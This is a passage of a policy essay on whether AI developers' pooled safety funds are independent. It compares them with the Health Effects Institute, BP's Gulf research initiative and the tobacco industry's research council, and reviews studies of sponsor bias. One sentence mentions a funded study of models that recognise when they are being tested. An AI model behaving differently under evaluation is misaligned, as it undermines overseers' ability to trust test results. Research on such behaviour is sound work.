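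An AI fund could still use the same method. Developers have good reasons not to publish some of their safety tests, which may contain trade secrets or instructions for causing harm. An intermediary could hire a team to repeat the analysis in confidence and publish whether the developer's conclusions hold up. The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund mostly pay for new research, so this would fill a gap.

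### When the government's half shrinks

HEI's balance has weakened since 2025. The EPA gave it $25 million for 2015 to 2020 and the same amount for the next five years, according to EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)*. The new grant is worth $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a site that republishes federal spending data. This reduces the annual amount from $5 million to $3 million. The new grant began in September 2025, five months after the previous grant's official period ended.

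The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows some of the effect. In the year to June 2025, HEI received $2.2 million in EPA grants for its original air pollution programme, down from $4.3 million. It also received $5.3 million from industry, some of which may have been for oil and gas research. The EPA may therefore have supplied as little as 30% of the combined EPA and industry money for the original programme. But it more than doubled its payments for HEI's energy research, to $5.1 million, so it still provided more than half of the institute's total income.

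HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received that year, and its unrestricted reserves of $2.1 million would have covered about seven weeks of spending. Its industry funding is at least spread across many companies. The latest list of sponsors includes 19 makers of vehicles and engines, down from 28 in 2000, so HEI could probably survive losing any one of them.

There is no public sign that the EPA cut the grant because it disliked HEI's findings. The agency was shrinking its own research too. *Please Prevent EPA from Reprogramming Appropriated Funds*, a March 2026 letter from 86 organisations and individuals, asked Congress to stop the EPA from closing its research office.

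The government's aims have also moved closer to the industry's. The new grant's official goals include "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs". In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Equal funding protects research only if the funders want different things, so it does little if a government and an industry both want looser rules.

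The same could happen in AI safety, because a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may do little to counter their influence.

### BP's fixed $500 million

In May 2010, while its damaged well was still leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico, BP promised to pay $500 million for research over ten years. BP made some early grants to universities in the region and to NIH, but the White House and the governors of the Gulf states wanted a say in the rest. In March 2011 BP signed an agreement with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five states.

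The agreement created a board of 20 scientists, ten appointed by BP and ten by the alliance. Rita Colwell, a microbiologist who had led the National Science Foundation, chaired the board. It ran open competitions with outside reviewers. Researchers could publish without BP's approval and had to make their data public.

BP was more restrictive when it wrote the terms alone. In the summer of 2010 it offered Gulf scientists consulting contracts for the coming legal fight over environmental damage, which barred them from publishing their data for years. The research initiative therefore owed its freedom to its agreement rather than to any general enthusiasm at BP for open science.

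Because the total was fixed in advance, BP lost its easiest way to punish unwelcome findings, which was to withhold future funding. In 2015, a team that included Samantha Joye of the University of Georgia reported that chemical dispersants could slow the microbes that break down oil. BP had used about 1.8 million gallons of dispersant after the spill. If BP had been deciding each year whether to keep funding the research, the board might have worried about the next payment. But BP owed the money whatever the scientists found, and it kept paying while it fought the American government in court.

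By the time the initiative ended in 2020, its researchers had published more than a thousand papers and shared thousands of datasets. Published assessments praise the long-term funding, the board's independence and the data rules. But many of the people who wrote them had run the initiative or received its grants, so they are better evidence of how much research the initiative produced than of whether BP influenced that research. A better test of BP's influence would compare the initiative's findings with those of similar studies that BP didn't fund.

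But when the fixed sum ran out, researchers running long-term studies of the Gulf had to find other money, even if their most useful results were still years away.

Freedom to publish also doesn't protect researchers from having to hand over their correspondence in a lawsuit. In 2012 BP used a court order to obtain more than 3,000 emails from two scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution who had helped estimate the size of the leak. That work was separate from the initiative, but any researcher whose results might affect a lawsuit faces the same risk. Because developers now face lawsuits over safety, an AI fund could reasonably offer to pay its grantees' legal costs.

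### The Council for Tobacco Research

The American cigarette companies founded the council, under another name, after studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 they published a statement in hundreds of newspapers, promising to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They also promised that a respected scientist would lead the work, advised by a board of scientists with no interest in the industry.

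The tobacco companies formally kept much of that promise. Outside scientists sat on the advisory board and reviewed grant applications. Grantees at universities were generally free to publish, and many did respectable research. But much of it concerned the basic biology of disease instead of what cigarettes do to people. The companies could cite this work as proof that they took the problem seriously, and argue for decades that scientists needed to do more research before anyone could be sure.

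From the 1960s the council also had "special projects", which didn't go through the scientific board. Industry lawyers chose them, often to find evidence that something other than smoking caused disease or to develop friendly witnesses for trials. Readers who saw the council's name on the resulting papers could mistake this work for the rest of its research.

Ordinary review didn't always protect a grantee from pressure either. Freddy Homburger found growths in the throats of hamsters that had breathed smoke. He later testified that the council pressed him not to call the growths cancer and threatened his future funding.

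Outsiders learned most of this through lawsuits and leaks. The companies had tried to keep documents about the special projects secret, but in 1992 Lee Sarokin, a federal judge in New Jersey, quoted from them in an order. An appeals court overturned the order and removed him from the case. In 1994 a former paralegal leaked thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used them to describe how lawyers had picked projects. An internal Philip Morris memo from 1978, which also came out in litigation, described the council as an industry "shield".

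Legal settlements in 1998 closed the council and made millions of pages public. In 2006, more than 50 years after the newspaper statement, another federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades, partly by presenting the council as independent. An AI fund shouldn't expect anyone to discover a similar problem sooner unless its rules make discovery easy.

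The tobacco industry also used other bodies, including its Center for Indoor Air Research, which funded a study disputing the harm from second-hand smoke. The study was by Enstrom, who later criticized the particle research. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* includes a chapter on how the industry denied and distorted the evidence that second-hand smoke is harmful.

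### Six safeguards

The three histories suggest six things to look for in an intermediary.

| Safeguard | Health Effects Institute | Gulf initiative | Tobacco council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed before results | For about five years at a time | For ten years | No |
| Decision-makers the sponsor can't remove | Largely, since neither side can choose directors alone | Largely, since BP chose only half the board | No, company executives controlled the council |
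| Balanced funders | Yes, but less so since 2025 | No, one company | No, one industry |
| Publication without sponsor approval | Yes | Yes | Often on paper, less reliably in practice |
| Disclosed conflicts | Yes, with rules for stepping aside | Yes, papers acknowledged the funding | No, the lawyers' role was secret |
| Administrator that doesn't depend on one client | Partly, since the EPA provides over half its income | Yes, the alliance had other funders | No |

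An outside scientific board and a right to publish weren't enough, because the tobacco council had versions of both. The intermediaries differed most clearly in what a sponsor could do after an unwelcome result. BP was the only funder of the Gulf initiative but couldn't easily take its money back. HEI's sponsors can leave every five years, but if a car maker left in anger, the EPA and the car maker's competitors would remain. The cigarette companies faced neither obstacle.

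This suggests that committing money in advance can partly make up for having only one funder, and that having several funders can partly make up for not committing money in advance. But the commitment has to be firm. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and later reduced the pledge. The foundation also had no other major funder and no outside party like the Gulf states to choose half its board.

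Three cases can't prove which safeguards matter most. HEI and the Gulf initiative also worked under close public attention, and regulators could use their findings. Both conditions may have encouraged good behaviour regardless of the rules.

### How the AI funds compare

The next table applies the same list to the three main joint programmes. "Unmet" means the published arrangements conflict with the safeguard, and "undisclosed" means the public documents don't show whether it is met.

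| Safeguard | AI Safety Fund, under the Forum | Alignment Project | Multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed before results | Met for the original pledges, though payment terms are undisclosed | Unmet for DSIT's grants, undisclosed for others | Unmet for Schmidt Sciences' longer grants, undisclosed for others |
| Decision-makers the sponsor can't remove | Unmet | Undisclosed | Unmet |
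| Balanced funders | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Publication without sponsor approval | Undisclosed | Met for DSIT's grants, undisclosed for others | Undisclosed |
| Disclosed conflicts | Undisclosed for grants | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Administrator that doesn't depend on one client | Unmet | Met for developers, but AISI depends on the government | Met, but the administrator is also a funder |

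The AI Safety Fund has moved in the wrong direction by becoming less independent of the developers. Its first administrator, the Meridian Institute, had clients in many fields, but the Forum, which now runs the fund, depends on the developers. Current grantees have some security because the companies pledged the original money in 2023, before they knew the results of the research. But the fund has little left, so grantees that want more support depend on new pledges from companies that have now seen their work.

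DSIT's contract for the Alignment Project has good terms on publication, but its funding commitment is weak because the department can end a grant at short notice. BP's agreement was better on both points. The simplest way AISI could strengthen the commitment is to promise to finish paying any grant that meets its agreed milestones, whatever the findings.

The programme's funding may well be balanced. OpenAI supplies about a fifth of it, so the coalition could probably continue without OpenAI. But outsiders cannot judge the developers' combined share until Anthropic, Microsoft and the others publish how much they contribute.

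The multi-agent call was designed without an independent board, and the funders choose the projects themselves. Their separate budgets offer some protection, but not to a researcher whose only offer comes from Google.

Many of the entries are "undisclosed", and the funds could fill in most of those in an afternoon by publishing each funder's contribution, the publication clause in each contract, and the rules for declaring conflicts. Changing who appoints the board or holds the money would be harder because the developers would have to give up power, but a fund could ask for these changes when it raises its next round. For example, if a developer pledges £10 million over five years and pays £2 million a year, an embarrassing result at the end of the second year puts the remaining £6 million at risk. If the developer pays the administrator the whole £10 million at the start, publishing that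 result doesn't put any of the pledge at risk.

The tobacco council's special projects suggest that every project carrying a fund's name should go through the same review, including projects by grantees the Forum invites without an open call. The Forum can reasonably invite a good team to fill an urgent gap, but it should publish who proposed the project, who reviewed it and whether any developer asked for it.

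## Studies of sponsor influence and the legitimacy developers gain

The cigarette companies' lawyers secretly chose some of the tobacco council's projects, but a sponsor can influence research without cheating. It can pay honest scientists to study convenient questions, or to use methods that seldom produce unfavorable results. Most measurements of sponsor influence come from medicine, where companies have long paid for tests of their own products.

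### Results that favour the sponsor

The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 studies with other funders found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 company-funded studies would. The company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

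Lundh and colleagues rated the first result as moderate-quality evidence and the second as low-quality. Only four papers compared what the studies reported about harms, too few to show a difference either way.

The company-funded studies assigned patients to treatments as carefully as the other studies did, and were better at keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. If the company-funded studies were biased, the bias must come from choices that the usual checklists miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. Companies may also sponsor the more promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap without any bias. That explains less well why conclusions matched the results less often in company-funded studies.

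Testers of an AI model can make the same kind of choice. A team that attacks a model only with well-known tricks can follow its plan exactly, publish everything and still make the model look safer than it is.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, could meet a lower statistical standard when they were looking for benefits. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a fairly weak standard (p below 0.1). A later collaboration with academics tested whether leaving Facebook affected votes in the 2020 American election. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, with p = 0.015. The p-value rose to 0.076 after the team adjusted for the number of things it had tested, which is good practice, so the team didn't count the effect as significant.

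Meta also had to approve the designs of the election studies, and it used 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. Even with an independent grant committee, an AI developer could do something similar by giving grantees a more carefully guarded version of a model than the one it sells.

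Pooled funding may weaken a sponsor's influence on results. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the company's product in 92% of the 303 trials that companies funded alone and 80% of the 106 that also had other funders. This is the closest medical evidence on mixed coalitions, but it is only suggestive. Companies may fund the whole trial when they are most confident in the product, and trials that failed and drew little attention are less likely to be among the most cited.

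### Which questions get asked

A sponsor can affect what the public knows without changing any results, by choosing which questions to fund. By September 2017 researchers had published at least 36 studies of how companies influence research agendas in various fields. Nineteen compared the topics of company-funded and other research, and found that companies tend to favour work on things they can sell. Seven used companies' internal documents, some of which described plans to reshape whole fields to support a legal or political position. The other ten were surveys and interviews of researchers, who generally knew about the risk of such influence.

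The topic comparisons can't establish whether the money changed researchers' plans or went to researchers whose plans already suited the sponsor. Either way, the effect on the public can be much the same. Suppose ten honest teams test AI models for a dangerous ability, and each publishes five studies. Five teams use a method that detects the ability in 60% of models, and the other five use one that detects it in 20%. Across all 50 studies, 40% report the ability. If a sponsor then pays the second group to publish twice as many studies, the share falls to 33%, though no team has changed its method or hidden a result.

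Companies can influence research by funding scientists whose methods tend to produce favorable results, which philosophers of science call industrial selection. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research on drugs for irregular heartbeats, where companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe. The funding made some of those scientists prominent, which gave their methods more influence on other researchers.

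A company can also fund good research on other causes of a problem. Tobacco companies promoted work on asbestos and lung cancer, and Coca-Cola paid for studies of exercise and obesity. Seven of the 11 grants in the AI Safety Fund's second round concern biological or computer attacks, where much of the blame would fall on the attacker. These grants differ from the earlier examples because a study of whether a model helps an attacker also tests the developer's product, and a bad result would put pressure on the developer to fix it. The absence of grants on developers' own conduct is a better reason for concern than the focus on attacks.

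*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), the newest detailed study of topic choice, examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the 295 papers disclosed a tie anywhere in the text, so more than half of the papers with ties did not disclose them. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

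Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that company ties were more common than average in research on why people share misinformation. They were rarer in research on how platforms work, which is more likely to implicate a company's product. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies caused this pattern, and they didn't test whether the ties affected findings. Their definition of a tie is also broad enough to include having written a paper with a Microsoft employee three years ago, which is a much weaker connection than accepting a grant to study Microsoft.

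A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. A third of the papers with academic editors had an editor with recent company ties. A coalition that recruits its reviewers from the best-known people in a field may therefore bring company ties into its selection process even if no company employee takes part.

### Company money in AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits were a much larger source of acknowledged funding, supporting about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022.

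The company-funded papers were cited more, with a median of 86 citations against 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding. They also drew on a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77% of the citations they made going to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for the public and nonprofit group. That gap is too small to suggest that company grants have greatly changed the choice of subjects. Gnewuch and colleagues also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular because it favours other company-funded work, but papers with other kinds of funding favoured their own group even more.

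*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 28% of 58,687 papers on language processing had at least one author from a company, and that the share was more than a third in 2024. Companies therefore influence AI research more by employing people than by giving grants. The main organisation behind language-processing conferences didn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a checkbox for this to the submission form.

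None of these counts measures bias in AI safety findings. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asserts that industry's dominance has already affected what safety researchers investigate. This is plausible because companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and academics can't easily study models they can't access. But the cause would be who owns the models, and a pooled fund could either reduce the effect or make it worse.

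### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known statement of the critical view, argues that large technology companies get the same things from funding universities as tobacco companies did: a responsible image, influence over institutions and research questions, and a supply of friendly academics.

Their data cover computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards from a large technology company. The figure rose to 32 of 33 when they included student funding and past jobs, including internships.

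Those percentages leave out 16 ethics researchers whose funding could not be traced. If they are included, the share with direct funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The share was also 58% among AI professors in general, so companies appear to fund AI professors widely rather than single out ethicists. A university looking for an AI ethicist with no company ties would probably find few candidates.

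Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge limits to their comparison between technology and tobacco companies. Lawsuits exposed what the tobacco companies intended, but nobody has comparable records for technology companies, and they don't claim to prove deliberate manipulation. They also accept that most people think technology has done more good than harm, which most people don't think of cigarettes. And academics often need the owner's help to study an AI system, whereas they could study cigarettes by buying them.

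The comparison is most useful as a warning that good research can benefit its sponsor. The tobacco council's grantees did a lot of respectable science, and the companies' lawyers showed jurors a list of the universities the council supported. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore favour cutting ties between companies and academics over merely disclosing them. In AI safety, academics would then lose access to companies' models as well as their money.

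### Do readers trust the work less?

People seem to discount research when a company is involved. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, ran three experiments on imaginary research into food safety. In the first, 526 Americans read about a study of trans fats by some combination of Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and a campaigning nonprofit. They then rated how fairly the partners would behave, such as whether they would hide inconvenient findings.

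Including a company clearly lowered the ratings across the experiments, and people who expected less fairness were less willing to treat the research as a legitimate source of knowledge. Some participants thought the company would find a way to influence the work whoever else took part, so a coalition's public and charitable partners may not reassure everybody.

*Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* (2019), by some of the same researchers, tested safeguards in two experiments. The first had 1,263 participants. Some read that the university researchers would work at arm's length from the other partners, the safeguard closest to a neutral intermediary. Others read about an independent advisory board or a promise to publish all the data. Each safeguard seemed to help only a little. In the second experiment, with 1,076 participants, combining two or three safeguards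 added little.

The first experiment may understate the benefit, because the comparison group also read that the partners were introducing some procedure to protect the research. A sentence about an arm's-length process is also much less convincing than a reputation like the one the Health Effects Institute earned over decades. Still, a new AI fund shouldn't expect to win the public's trust by announcing good rules, which matter because they protect the research.

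It isn't clear that having a government in charge helps much either. *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks* describes a 2013 British survey in which 66% of people said they had a great deal of trust, or complete trust, in university scientists, compared with 34% for government scientists and 32% for industry scientists. If attitudes to AI research are similar, the Alignment Project's university grantees may do more for its credibility than the government department that runs it.

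In experiments reported in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, people believed a scientist's claim less after learning that the scientist had a conflict of interest, but not after learning that the scientist was sloppy or poorly educated. Another study found that the quality of the methods mattered much more to readers than the funder, so the strength of their reaction to funding probably depends on how much they are told about the work.

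Specialists have more information, but they disagree about whom to trust. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, several of whom doubted the rigour or neutrality of company research. One, who worked at a nonprofit, paid for student fellowships at universities partly for this reason. Another thought that AI safety researchers were prejudiced against traditional academia, because much of the work they admired had come from elsewhere.

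All the experiments measured trust in the research, but a sponsor may care more about whether people trust the sponsor. A paper that thanks the AI Safety Fund doesn't show readers the names of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so they may not discount the research as industry-funded. The companies can still name the fund when they want to show that they support outside scrutiny.

### What the companies gain

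Critics say developers get a great deal of credit for very little money. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) is direct evidence that the companies wanted credit for keeping their promise at the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. It calls the AI Safety Fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment".

Grants help with part of that promise, but a researcher who wants to report a weakness also needs permission to look for it, access to the right model and someone at the company who has to respond. The grants didn't guarantee any of these. The disclosure process that the companies announced the same day was for developers to share their own findings.

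Pooling also lets each funder announce the whole sum. OpenAI, whose only known contribution is $1 million, introduced "a new $10 million AI Safety Fund" alongside the three other companies and mentioned the philanthropies further down. It noted in a footnote that the Packard Foundation hadn't yet formally committed its share. OpenAI expected more contributions from other partners, but the Frontier Model Forum still puts the total at "$10 million+" in 2026.

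Governments add to the credit developers get for funding safety research. Six partners joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, but the British government named only OpenAI and Microsoft in the title of its announcement. Microsoft got this publicity without publishing how much it had given.

The amounts are tiny for companies of this size. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026), OpenAI took in $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour.

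| Amount | Time OpenAI needs to take in as much |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's known grant to the AI Safety Fund, $1 million | 13 minutes |
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, $7.5 million | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| The whole AI Safety Fund, a little over $10 million | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| The three main joint programmes together, about $55 million | 12 hours |

Relative to revenue, OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project is equivalent to a £7.50 gift from a person earning £40,000 a year. The comparison is a little unfair for the first grant, which OpenAI made when its revenue was much lower. Revenue isn't spare cash either, and OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. But a company that can lose that much in three months can afford a grant of this size.

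Critics had earlier seen a similar pattern in the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found in 2016. It brought companies together with universities and civil society groups to study good practice. Abdalla and Abdalla quote a complaint that the nonprofit members had no power and that their presence ended up "serving a legitimating function". Access Now, a human rights group, left because it hadn't seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes. The parallel is only partial, because a fund at least pays for research that continues after the announcement.

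*The case for independent AI safety funding*, an undated appeal from a competing fund, makes a more practical objection. It acknowledges that AI companies do significant safety research, but argues that they have reason to prefer solutions that improve their finances. The fund was seeking donors, so it had an interest too, though a much smaller one than a developer has.

### How the funds' supporters can reply

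One reply to concerns about sponsor influence is that the companies don't choose the grants, as OpenAI said of its money for the Alignment Project. This reply was stronger for the AI Safety Fund before the companies' own Frontier Model Forum took it over. The Forum hasn't said who reviewed the proposals in the 2025 round.

Independent selection addresses the worry about biased research better than the complaint that companies gain credit too easily. A company that pays for honest scrutiny of its products and accepts the results deserves some credit, but the complaint is about credit out of proportion to the scrutiny. It would still apply to a perfectly independent fund that paid only for small or harmless studies.

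Supporters can also point out that grants reach critics. The AI Safety Fund promised in its original calls that criticising its funders wouldn't rule anyone out. The Alignment Project includes the ELLIS Institute's potentially embarrassing study of models that recognise when they are being tested, even though the British government is paying for it. But a study of whether a company broke its own safety promises would test a fund's tolerance more than a study of models does, and the AI Safety Fund never invited one.

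The companies' strongest reply is probably that their grants are a small part of what they spend on safety. OpenAI argues that outsiders can hardly do some alignment research because it needs frontier models and so much computing. It also says that it puts much of its internal effort into methods that can keep pace with more capable models. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* also states that the leading developers do most of the safety research on the largest models. On a rough estimate, Anthropic's internal safety computing may cost around $150 million a quarter, almost three times the combined size of the joint programmes.

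So a two-hour grant doesn't measure a company's whole effort. But internal research doesn't provide an outside check, and a company can decide not to publish it. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, four Meta employees gave Congress documents that the employees said showed the company had suppressed research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions were to protect children's privacy. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute, so independent research is worth paying for even when a company does far more of its own.

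A small grant can also matter a lot to the people who receive it. OpenAI's $7.5 million was enough to fund about 12 of the Alignment Project's 60 projects. The AI Safety Fund's $10 million was a large sum for the field in 2023. By Transformer's count, Coefficient Giving spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. This argument weakens as the field grows. OpenAI's grant is 0.4% of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects funders to give in 2026, so a developer that wants the same credit in future should expect to give more.

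### From good publicity to political influence

A company's better reputation is fairly harmless if it only leads to flattering headlines. It matters more if the company uses it to argue against regulation, or if grantees become reluctant to criticise the company in public.

Disclosure is weak in policy debates too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes an AI policy proposal that didn't disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The five included a vice president at Meta and the founders of several AI companies. The proposal called for more evidence before regulation, and a lawmaker who knew about these affiliations might have read it differently.

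Abdalla and Abdalla also report that Eric Schmidt, while at Google, cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning the funding. Their source is the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit that received money from Google's competitor Oracle. Google pointed to the Oracle money to question the group's work, which suggests that Google also thought funding could influence research.

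For the AI funds, a researcher could search the companies' submissions on proposed laws for mentions of the grants and check what the companies ask for in the same documents. If a company cited the AI Safety Fund as a reason not to require outside testing, that would be much stronger evidence of political use than the 2023 announcement. Citing the fund while supporting such a requirement would count in the company's favour.

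Softened criticism is harder to detect because it consists mostly of things people don't say. Researchers could compare how often grantees criticised the funders before and after their grants, and do the same for applicants who narrowly missed out. Confidential interviews would help, especially with people who chose not to apply. The comparison should continue after the grants end, since grantees hoping for renewal have the most reason to stay quiet just before the renewal decision.
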